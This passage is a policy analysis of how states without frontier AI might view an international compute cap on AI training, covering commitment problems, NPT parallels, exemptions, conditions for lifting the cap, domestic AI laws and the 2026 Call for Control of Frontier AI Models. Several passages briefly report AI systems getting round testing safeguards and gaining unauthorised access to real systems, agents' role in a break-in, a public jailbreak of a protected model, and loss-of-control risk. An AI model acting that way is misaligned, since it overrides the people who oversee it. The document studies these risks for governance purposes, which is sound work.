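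A threatened state would also be slow to respond. Work on the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). The class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI sped up the search for weaknesses in submarines, a rival could find new ones faster than shipyards could fix them. This would matter greatly to Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines.

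Most states without frontier AI have no nuclear weapons, so the dispute over whether nuclear deterrence would work against a state with superintelligence concerns them only indirectly. Germany and Japan rely on American weapons, which can deter Russia or China but not the United States. If deterrence held, it would keep the state with superintelligence from crushing its nuclear rivals, but that state could still dictate terms to states with no deterrent of their own.

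A state without frontier AI would have to rely on the restraint of the state that held superintelligence. According to the summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's interview, ethical and political constraints kept the United States from using its nuclear monopoly after the Second World War to conquer the world. This is evidence about American behaviour, but the monopoly lasted only four years. A superintelligence that kept the United States ahead would give every later president the same opportunity.

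### Promises of restraint

A leading state could try to reassure other states by promising not to use its advantage against them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such a promise believable. Their worst case is "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. They want to keep America's adversaries from starting a preventive war, and they identify two reasons why those adversaries might not believe a promise.

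The first is the power shift problem. A state that would be punished for breaking a promise today may later outgrow everyone able to punish it, and could then break the promise with little consequence. The second is the type shift problem, which is that governments change. Suppose each four-year presidential term brings a 5 percent chance of a president who breaks the promise. The chance that the promise has held throughout is then 77 percent after five terms and 60 percent after ten, so it falls below the 80 percent used for the wager in less than twenty years.

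| Commitment | Example | Weakness if the promiser comes to dominate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | A public vow to respect sovereignty | Few states could still punish a breach |
| Sunk costs | Resources spent now to show good faith | An aggressive state would pay too, and wait |
| Instalment costs | Regular future payments, whatever happens | An aggressive state would pay these too |
| Reducible costs | Assets in escrow, returned if the promise holds | Domination might be worth more than the assets |
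| Foreclosure guarantees | AI that cannot or will not help to trample others | Nobody knows how to build or check it reliably |

Foreclosure guarantees would be the most reassuring, because they would remove the option of trampling weaker states. Forethought proposes one for middle powers, in which a superintelligence would be built to refuse any request to crush them. It argues that the United States would give up little, since it could still defend itself and grow as rich as it liked.

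Patell and Guest explain why this would be difficult. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse to attack. Outsiders would have to check the systems they knew about and verify that no secret ones existed. An AI that refused to attack might still help invent technologies that someone else used in an attack, or help build a successor that would not refuse.

Forethought adds that the guarantee would bind the United States only if no American government could retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or destroy its data centres. Washington would have to hand over military and political power permanently. Forethought says that checking such an arrangement would be closer to predicting who would win a civil war than to testing a technical property. Patell and Guest warn that the guarantee would also suppress the ability to change an AI's goals, which many researchers consider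 necessary for preventing accidents. The strongest protection against domination could therefore make loss of control more likely.

Patell and Guest's modest nearer-term measures include regular diplomacy, internal rules on how the government uses AI, and principles of sovereignty written into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. They think several such measures together might be enough to make war look like the worse choice, because an adversary would probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible or whether Washington would abuse it.

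That standard is low because the audience can fight back. A non-frontier state that could never attack an American data centre gives Washington no comparable reason to reassure it. It would benefit from general commitments, such as one that American models will follow the UN Charter's principle of sovereignty towards every country, but not from a private understanding between Washington and Beijing. Allies may do better. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, but voters would probably object more to a broken promise to Britain or Japan.

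### How different states would see a cap

For weak states, a training cap has a great advantage over such promises because it would take effect before anyone had an overwhelming lead, while other states could still respond to cheating. It would also rely on inspections of chips and data centres, which are difficult but much easier than judging a future president's intentions.

States that have no nuclear weapons and aren't allied with either superpower, such as Indonesia and South Africa, have the strongest reason to want a cap because of this danger. Neither Washington nor Beijing is obliged to protect them. They can't protect themselves by improving their own defences, and they would still be exposed even if AI safety succeeded completely. Allies of the superpower likely to lose have almost as strong a reason, since its defeat could leave them worse off than neutral countries. Low-income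 states have a similar interest in a cap and are even less likely to find a patron.

The choice is harder for a close ally of the leader. In the payoff calculation used earlier, Britain or Japan might expect a small winner's advantage if America won and a very large one if China did. A cap that both powers obeyed would protect such an ally from a Chinese victory, but the ally would lose whatever America might have shared. A cap that only America obeyed would be the worst outcome. The ally could therefore reasonably oppose a cap with weak inspection that a neutral state would accept. It would be more likely to support a cap if it came to doubt America's lead or America's ability to control its AI systems, or if it expected to lose its value as an ally once the race was over.

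France, Britain and India have their own nuclear arsenals and can wait as long as they trust them. India also has no formal alliance to lose. If Pimpale is right, that trust could be misplaced within about ten years.

All of these states are worse off if they wait. Pimpale points out that a leading state has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the states behind it, and Forethought expects middle powers to lose influence as the United States pulls ahead. Washington is most likely to listen to its close allies, but they have the weakest reason to ask for a cap now. By the time they feel as exposed as Indonesia or South Africa, Washington may no longer need their help.

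## Why a cap may look like permanent exclusion

South Africa could fear a foreign superintelligence and still refuse to sign a treaty to prevent one. A training cap would set the same limit for every state, but it would leave each state with whatever it had when the treaty began. American companies would keep the models they have already trained, most of the world's AI chips and most of the people who have run very large training jobs. A country with none of these would be promising not to catch up until other governments agreed to lift the cap.

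### What the limit would stop

The limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low enough to cover models from countries that nobody regards as contenders for superintelligence. When a developer has not published its training compute, it can be roughly estimated with a standard approximation of about six operations per active parameter for every token in the training data. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any given token, and in many recent designs they are a small share of the total.

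SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 33 billion active parameters, trained on 8.2 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives an estimated training compute of about 1.6×10²⁴ operations. This method may give somewhat low estimates, since it gives 2.0×10²⁴ for the company's previous model, while the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) states a planned budget of about 2.5×10²⁴. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model from public universities and the national supercomputing centre, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI has estimates for the French company Mistral and for Aramco, the Saudi oil company.

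| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 1.6×10²⁴ (approximation) | 1.6 |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 2.5×10²⁴ (planned budget) | 2.5 |
| Apertus 70B | Public institutions, Switzerland | 6.3×10²⁴ (approximation) | 6.3 |
| Metabrain | Aramco, Saudi Arabia | 1.1×10²⁵ (Epoch AI) | 11 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral, France | 1.1×10²⁵ (Epoch AI) | 11 |
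| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral, France | 2.1×10²⁵ (Epoch AI) | 21 |
| Grok 3, for comparison | xAI, United States | 4.6×10²⁶ (Epoch AI) | 460 |

Epoch AI labels its French and Saudi figures "low-precision". It calculated the Mistral Large figure from the known cost of training and the price of renting chips. Even so, that figure would have to be more than ten times too high for the model to fit under the cap.

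All of these models would stay legal because they predate the treaty, but successors trained at the same scale would not be. To stay under the limit, SK Telecom could train a model of the same size on only 5 trillion tokens, or keep the data and cut the active parameters from 33 billion to 20 billion. It could also keep adapting A.X K2 if inspectors approved the work. The model's further training after the main run used roughly 0.3 trillion tokens, or about 6×10²² FLOP, which is below the draft's limit of 10²³ for older models. The Swiss team could add at most 240 billion tokens to Apertus in any one run, less than 2 percent of the original training data, so the team could not rebuild the model when its knowledge went out of date.

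Better methods might make up for the loss. A.X K2 was trained on fewer tokens than its predecessor from SK Telecom, A.X K1, yet scored over 30 points higher on some tests. One change was a new combination of techniques for handling long texts. Under the draft, however, Washington and Beijing could each veto adding a new technique to the approved list.

Countries that have not started yet would lose more. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, sets 3×10²⁴ FLOP, three times the cap, as the minimum for a model that could serve a country's own institutions. Such a model would still be well short of the frontier. South Korea would already have A.X K2 when it joined the treaty, but a country without a comparable model could not train one while the cap lasted. It could adapt another developer's open-weight model, which would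 be far cheaper and might well work better, but it would still depend on what others had chosen to publish.

The leaders would give up more in absolute terms. They would have to abandon their next generation of models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. But the leaders could still get better answers from finished models by letting them compute for longer, and the United States has the most chips for that.

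Whether a cap looks like permanent exclusion depends largely on its level. A cap of 10²⁵ would allow the Korean and Swiss models, but the French and Saudi models would be near or over it. A cap of 10²⁶ would allow all six. Epoch AI found 33 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025, only three of them from developers outside the United States and China. It put just two above 10²⁶, both American, although it had no figure for several others. A high cap would therefore have restricted almost only the leaders, but it would also have allowed much more capable models. A lower cap would be more cautious, but more of the burden would fall on states that were never competing at the frontier.

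### Who wants to train at the frontier

Few governments outside the United States and China seem to want frontier training for its own sake. Finland's foreign minister said in *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London* that Europe has neither the appetite nor the investment for the frontier race, and that this is "not necessarily only a bad thing". By her figures, Meta is spending around $125 billion on chips this year, more than Britain or Germany spent on defence last year, and is still struggling to catch up.

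She wants assured computing capacity instead. Finland stores grain, fuel and medicine so that nobody can narrow its choices in a crisis, and she would apply the same principle to computing. Close allies would identify what is indispensable, agree what must stay available in an emergency and test the arrangement in advance, so that no critical part of the system "can simply be switched off". She was sceptical of prohibition and called the idea that every risk can be banned in advance an illusion.

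Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) reaches a similar position. It describes four ways a middle power can gain more control over AI, none of which requires frontier training: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, pool resources with other states, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. Japan hedges by using Nvidia chips and American cloud services alongside Japanese-language models for government work. The European Union pools resources, but Chatham House says the EU will not become a frontier leader.

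South Korea is more ambitious. SK Telecom built both its models under a government programme for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can develop and use on its own terms. The company presents A.X K2 as a foundation for moving towards frontier-class models, though the reasons it gives are mostly about the Korean language and relying less on foreign products. France may have similar hopes for Mistral and the large campus planned for 2028.

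A cap at the level of today's largest runs would block little of what most non-frontier governments plan to do, but a cap at 10²⁴ operations would stop programmes meant to reduce their dependence on the leaders. Governments also sometimes object to losing an option they had no settled plan to use, as the history of nuclear weapons shows.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is the best-known treaty with two classes of member. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if that country had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

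Under Article II, every other member renounces nuclear weapons. Article III requires these members to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their civilian nuclear material, which the treaty does not require of the five. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges every member, including the five, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Inspectors could start checking the renunciation at once, but Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and provides no inspections to verify it.

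India helped to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then refused to sign it. Its diplomats argued that a fair treaty would restrain the growth of existing arsenals as well as the spread of weapons to new states. They pointed to a 1965 UN resolution that called for a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The treaty's cut-off date for recognition as a nuclear power rewarded states that had tested early, and only states that had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons had to accept inspections. In 1998, after India's second round of nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

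India had other motives too. China had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and a fairer treaty might not have persuaded Delhi to go without one. Other governments shared India's complaint and signed anyway. India refused, and in 2008 the main supplier countries still exempted it from their restrictions on nuclear trade, which gave it much of the civilian access that others had obtained by renouncing the bomb.

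The record of Article VI is mixed at best. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 now. Most of that reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War, and all five powers still have nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them, but none have concluded them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has expired (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), and China's arsenal is growing. Ninety-five states have signed a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has.

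The NPT originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. This left the non-nuclear members worse off, because they could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has still served most non-nuclear states reasonably well. Only four states outside the original five have nuclear weapons today: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. A country that gives up the bomb benefits a good deal if its neighbours do the same, even if the great powers keep theirs. An unequal AI cap could be worth signing for the same reason, but non-frontier governments have seen the nuclear powers keep their weapons despite Article VI and would probably want more than a promise to negotiate.

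### How an AI cap would differ

The most important difference from the NPT is that a cap could bind the leading states from the first day. Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear powers to pass on their weapons, but not to build more. Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the NPT, but their Article I forbids every party to develop superintelligence. The five nuclear powers already had nuclear weapons when the NPT was written, whereas nobody has a superintelligence yet, so a cap could take effect before any leading state has one to keep.

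A cap would leave existing models in place, so the new treaty's date would work much like 1 January 1967, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff for counting as a nuclear-weapon state. A model finished a week before the new treaty's date would be legal forever, while the same model finished just after it would be a violation. Every developer would therefore have a reason to start its largest run during the negotiations. A temporary freeze during the talks would help reduce that incentive.

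The inspections would also be more equal than under the NPT, because American and Chinese data centres would be open to inspection like everyone else's. But a Swiss university would have to show its training data to American and Chinese officials, and Swiss officials would have no right to approve American training runs.

AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. A country without a nuclear bomb can still run nuclear power stations, and inspectors can tell a power program from a weapons program fairly well, because reactors usually run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent and bombs need about 90 percent. No similar measure separates useful AI models from dangerous ones, as Mythos showed. Under a training cap, states would therefore have to forgo a technology that could help their hospitals and companies, which the NPT never required. The draft's exceptions for specific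 uses may not cover a general-purpose model in a national language.

Some proposals are much closer to the NPT. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The frontier models could come from a project run by the United States and its allies, which Belfield argues would be more legitimate and secure than projects run by companies or single countries. For a state outside the alliance, however, the result would be a permanent division between the states that build frontier AI and the states that only follow the rules. India would probably liken this to the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which it has long opposed.

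### How the purpose changes the grievance

A cap meant to prevent misuse tends to become a rule that lets some have a capability and denies it to others. The danger of misuse depends on who holds the model, so a government that trusts itself will see no reason to go without it. Mythos and Astra are already restricted this way, to vetted customers. If the cap is meant to prevent loss of control, it matters much less who builds the system, because one that nobody can control is as dangerous in California as in Shanghai. If it is meant to keep superintelligence out of another state's hands, the states leading in AI are the danger, and a cap that exempted them would be pointless.

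The exemptions that a leading state might claim show the difference.

| Claimed exemption | Cap against misuse | Cap against loss of control | Cap against foreign superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger models for the armed forces | Consistent, if soldiers count as trusted users | Inconsistent, because a military model can escape too | Defeats the purpose |
| Stronger models for vetted cyber defenders | Consistent, and probably useful | Consistent only below the dangerous level | Tolerable if other states get them too |
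| Large runs for safety research | Hard to justify | Arguable, if the containment holds | Gives the leader a head start |

The research exemption is the hardest case. Scientists may need to study fairly capable systems to learn how to control them, and Scher and colleagues list safety evaluations among the activities that could receive an exception. But a state allowed to study such systems would also learn how to build them. The exemption would be easier to accept if the work took place in a shared facility with scientists from many countries.

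Under the draft, the head of the technical body grants exceptions, and the United States and China can each veto them. Neither could exempt itself without the other's consent, but the two could agree to allow each other a military training run, and no third state would have a vote on it.

The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception to this pattern. It is aimed at deliberate harm, yet it bans the weapons for all 189 parties, with no privileged group. That was easier because biological weapons have no civilian use and the United States had already given up its own. Conversely, a cap meant to prevent loss of control could become discriminatory if the leading states claimed that only they could contain dangerous systems. It would stay universal only as long as governments believed that nobody could do so yet.

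### Access, benefits and votes

Guaranteed access to existing models would be the simplest compensation, and it might be enough for a state that would lose little from a cap. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join. Chatham House advises middle powers to trade their specialised capabilities for long-term access to advanced models, under formal agreements that set out when either side may suspend the arrangement.

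The NPT shows how such guarantees can weaken. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries formed a group to restrict nuclear exports despite Article IV, and many developing countries regarded this as a breach of the bargain. The American order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, showed that AI access can disappear faster. A guarantee would be stronger if copies of the models ran in data centres on the user country's territory, under the inspection that the treaty would require anyway. Developers would object, since each extra copy could be stolen. Access also doesn't maintain a country's ability to train models. The draft's option of presumed approval for some training runs below the cap would help with that if it covered public-interest models like Apertus.

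Belfield's proposed agency, like the IAEA, would promote research, access and the sharing of benefits, and would also check compliance with safeguards. The IAEA funds most of its technical assistance from voluntary contributions but charges its members for inspections, so the assistance that poor countries value most has the less secure budget. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would pay the regular budget. This would spare poor countries the cost but give those two countries control of any programme for sharing benefits.

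The benefits to be shared are less obvious. A cap prevents the gains that larger models might have brought, so the benefits would have to come from existing models and specialised ones, such as medical models. The NPT's Article V promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but these explosions turned out to have almost no benefits. States without frontier AI would be safer asking for a share of something concrete, such as computing time.

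Giving states without frontier AI a vote would address their complaint most directly. Scher and colleagues say that their Executive Council "emulates" the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members, most of which have no nuclear weapons, while the council would start with two members. It could invite other states to debate and show them sensitive information, without giving them a vote. This is meant to keep decisions fast, because every decision requires consensus and each added member could veto it.

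Extra vetoes would also make the cap harder to lower as well as harder to raise. A state that feared a foreign superintelligence could block any increase, but another member could block a reduction that better training methods had made necessary. One solution would be to let a small group lower the cap quickly and to require broad agreement to raise it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances offers a model for the rule on raising it. Since 1990 its votes have required a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The protocol also gave developing countries extra time to comply and a fund to pay for the transition, and China and India joined after that. Extra time would not work for an AI cap, because a dangerous training run is no safer in a developing country, but the voting rule and the fund could.

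*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system that would give states more power than a vote, by letting each bloc disable much of the others' AI compute through chips that stop working without a current licence. A narrower version would give each bloc a veto over training runs that push the frontier. A coalition of middle powers with such a veto would not need to rely on American or Chinese promises. But the hardware does not yet exist in a form that rivals would trust, and it is hard to see why Washington would let a country like Brazil shut down American data centres.

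### Conditions for lifting the cap

Whether the exclusion is permanent depends on how the cap ends. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, calls a condition that raises the limit once somebody has met it a "relaxation condition". His paper assumes a compute cap like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, with the NATO states and China as signatories. He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- accuracy: whether the condition captures the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper
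- preservation of sovereignty: whether a state that changes its mind has a way out
- verifiability: whether everyone can tell that somebody has met the condition
- precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties

He ranks them in that order, assuming that the signatories take AI risk about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. He then grades seven options.

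| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One global project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
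| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. It scores best on accuracy but is hard to verify. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap on false grounds.

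A condition based on incidents is easier to check, but somebody who wanted the cap to stay could cause incidents on purpose. If a condition based on a global project names a state that must take part, Finke observes, that state gains considerable influence over whether the agreement continues. A bloc of non-frontier states could ask to be named.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. These conditions would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. He takes the idea of settling the details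 later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but would have the restrictions apply from the start.

This design is fairly attractive to a government that fears exclusion. Nothing in it is permanent, and the members would have to agree on the terms, so they would keep the kind of leverage that the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995. Finke also expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit, through better data and methods. At the historical rate of threefold improvement a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after five years match a run of 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP at the start, which is in the range of Grok 3. Developers in South Korea or Switzerland could then approach the level at which the leaders had stopped. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research behind that improvement, so the same cap would leave these developers much further behind.

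A government that fears domination should like Finke's plan less. If the talks fail, the cap can end, and the companies with the most chips will have had years to prepare. Finke warns that developers would use the time before a fixed expiry to get ready. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might not be enough and plan for one that could last decades. Finke also suggests that if unanimity proves too difficult, the approval of a chosen subset of signatories could be enough. If that subset were the United States and China, those two could again decide without the other members.

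His required conditions do not mention concentration of power by name, although "catastrophic societal developments" could include it. A non-frontier state could ask for an explicit condition, such as that no country holds more than half of the world's AI compute when the cap rises. By Finke's criteria, this would be easy to verify, because the treaty would already include a register of chips. It would be less accurate, because a state can also dominate through better methods, and Washington would see it as an attack on its sovereignty. With the American share at 72 percent, the condition might also never be met, so a state that wanted the cap lifted some day could end up making it permanent.

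The closest precedent for using numerical limits to divide strength among states is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Finke regards as relatively successful. It limited Japan's capital ships to three-fifths of the American or British tonnage. The treaty slowed an arms race for more than a decade, but Japan came to resent its smaller share, demanded parity and ended the treaty by giving notice in 1934 that it would leave.

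## What non-frontier governments have prohibited and asked for

Governments without frontier AI seldom say whether they want a training cap or which danger it should prevent. The best evidence of their views is their domestic rules and the international statements their leaders have signed. Most of their prohibitions restrict what people do with AI systems, but the most widely signed joint statement of the second half of 2026 was about AI systems escaping human control.

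### Prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

The August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues is the fullest record of domestic rules. It covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions: Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa; and Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. The team chose them for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read, and it warns against generalising from them.

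Five researchers read the official texts of statutes, regulators' guidance, national strategies and bills, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The researchers included documents that defined general-purpose AI, or a subclass such as generative AI, or that addressed a risk specific to such models. From the 101 documents that qualified, they extracted every provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (including how to detect breaches), and reporting serious incidents.

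Prohibitions can target a model's capabilities, its use, or the outcomes of that use. If a model could design a dangerous virus, a capability prohibition would make the model itself unlawful, whatever anyone did with it. A use prohibition would forbid people to design such viruses with it, and an outcome prohibition would apply once a virus had harmed someone. Each type needs different enforcement.

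| Target | Prohibitions | Share | What enforcement depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | 90 | 71% | Policing what people and companies do |
| Capability | 24 | 19% | Testing systems in advance |
| Outcome | 13 | 10% | Incident reports and liability |

Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. Most of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates, and none sets a capability threshold.

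A training cap would most closely resemble a capability prohibition, because it would apply before anyone had used the model or been harmed by it. Domestic law offers negotiators few precedents. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which models a rule covers. Elsewhere, legislators describe the kind of model or the kind of content it produces. Three-quarters of the binding instruments in the sample do not define the class of models.

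Most of the rules are also weak. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a binding rule that requires developers to submit their models for evaluation, and almost no public body that evaluates models has the power to act on its findings. South Korea comes closest, because its binding duties to assess and manage risk apply to developers as well as to companies that use their models. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria have all drafted bills with mandatory duties for providers, but none had become law by the end of July.

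The EU treats the most serious dangers mainly as risks for companies to assess. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction among the risks that developers of the largest models should examine. The code binds only the companies that sign it, although the AI Act imposes legal duties on the same developers. A government that took this approach might be very worried about biological weapons and still have no prohibition for Schwab and colleagues to count.

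### From laws to fears

The counts are poor evidence that non-frontier governments worry about how people use AI in their own countries but hardly at all about runaway systems or AI-designed weapons, because governments base laws on what they can enforce as well as what they fear.

Schwab and colleagues write that these states must govern models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot "license or tax". Their example is sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the developer's choice of training data and safety tuning, but people may produce it wherever the model is available. Police in Lima can arrest someone for making such images but cannot make an American company retrain its model, so Peru's legislators have good reason to prohibit the use even if they would rather the capability did not exist.

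The counts also depend on how the researchers selected documents. They treated loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as dangers specific to advanced general-purpose models, so they included even documents about AI in general that had a provision on either. Because they were looking for weapons provisions, it is informative that they found only one prohibition. However, most states had already outlawed biological weapons by other means and may have seen no need for a separate rule about models.

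Cyberattacks got no such special treatment. A technology-neutral law counted only if it named a harm specific to general-purpose AI and expressly covered what AI systems produce or do. Ordinary hacking laws fail this test, even though they forbid AI-assisted break-ins as much as any others. The absence of cyber prohibitions is therefore very weak evidence of whether governments fear AI-assisted attacks.

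Schwab and colleagues also left out everything on defence and national security. AI laws often exempt the armed forces, and military rules are often secret, so the researchers could not have told a missing rule from an unpublished one. But a government would be most likely to discuss enemy cyberattacks or a rival's superintelligence in its defence and security documents. Governments are certainly working on AI for defence. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2026, ministers promise to share lessons on testing advanced models and to look for ways to develop AI for their armed forces together.

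A survey of domestic laws could hardly include the danger of another state controlling a superintelligence, because no parliament outside the United States can prohibit the American government from owning one. Domestic law is less able to address this danger than the other two that a cap might target, so the danger's absence from those laws is not evidence that governments are unconcerned.

A government's AI laws and its concern about AI are only loosely connected, as South Africa and South Korea show. South Africa had no provision that met the researchers' test, and its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026. Five months later its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed an international statement demanding that AI stay under human control. South Korea, which has some of the strongest binding rules in the sample, was not among the statement's first signatories.

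The survey ended on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, and few legislatures could have responded by then. Australia announced the Medicare breach almost two months after the survey ended.

The Emirati prohibitions on loss of control need careful interpretation. At the federal level, the strongest ones apply only within particular sectors. None of the researchers read Arabic well, so they relied on AI-assisted translation for Arabic documents and asked experts to settle discrepancies. They also generally recorded one provision for each section of a document, so one long document can add many entries. Several entries about human control could therefore reflect either a government's concern about the issue or thorough drafting.

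Anton Leicht argues that middle powers cannot bind the US government and should concentrate on regulating how AI is deployed on their own territory. If he is right, the 90 use prohibitions show governments acting where they have some power. Schwab and colleagues set out to test his views but say the published record is too thin to settle the matter. They think states can close many gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit.

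### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Leaders can use a joint statement to ask for measures they could not enforce at home. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations in New York.

Støre had explained his reasons a few days earlier, after a researcher at Anthropic publicly warned about the speed of AI development. He said his government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (interview in Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

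The text, which Stubb's office published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites AI systems that got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. It insists that AI remain "under human direction, oversight and control". The signatories then make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
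- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

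The Call does not ask for a training cap, a pause or any other limit on development, and it names no capability threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call is not binding and creates no new agency, so governments would still have to negotiate all the details.

#### Who signed

The first list had 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American or South Asian country signed.

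The Call stayed open for endorsement, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission as endorsers. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentions France's absence in its headline. Later that week President Emmanuel Macron supported an international AI organisation, which may be why some accounts list France as a signatory, but supporting such a body is different from signing the Call.

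Seven of the nineteen individual jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied were on the first list: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The Call asks for mandatory testing, but by July none of the seven except Germany, which is bound by EU law, had required developers to have their models evaluated. A government may reasonably hesitate to require evaluations alone, since the developer could respond by keeping its best models out of that country. A developer is less likely to do that if several governments make the demand together.

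#### Thresholds without a cap

A cap would stop a developer from starting a training run. With the institution in the Call, governments would meet only after a model had been trained and found to have crossed a threshold. By then, someone might already be trying to steal the model. The Call does not specify who would measure the model, whether the developer would have to report the result, or what the governments could decide.

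Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is more ambitious than the text of the proposal, because the agency has inspectors and a board on which most members have no nuclear weapons. A similar AI institution would give non-frontier states a vote on what happens next, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not guarantee. States could also eventually negotiate a cap there.

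The vague wording probably helped to attract signatures. A threshold for help with biological weapons would target misuse. A threshold for AI that can do its own research could address both loss of control and a foreign state's path to superintelligence. Kazakhstan and Germany could sign the same sentence with different thresholds in mind and argue later about which to adopt.

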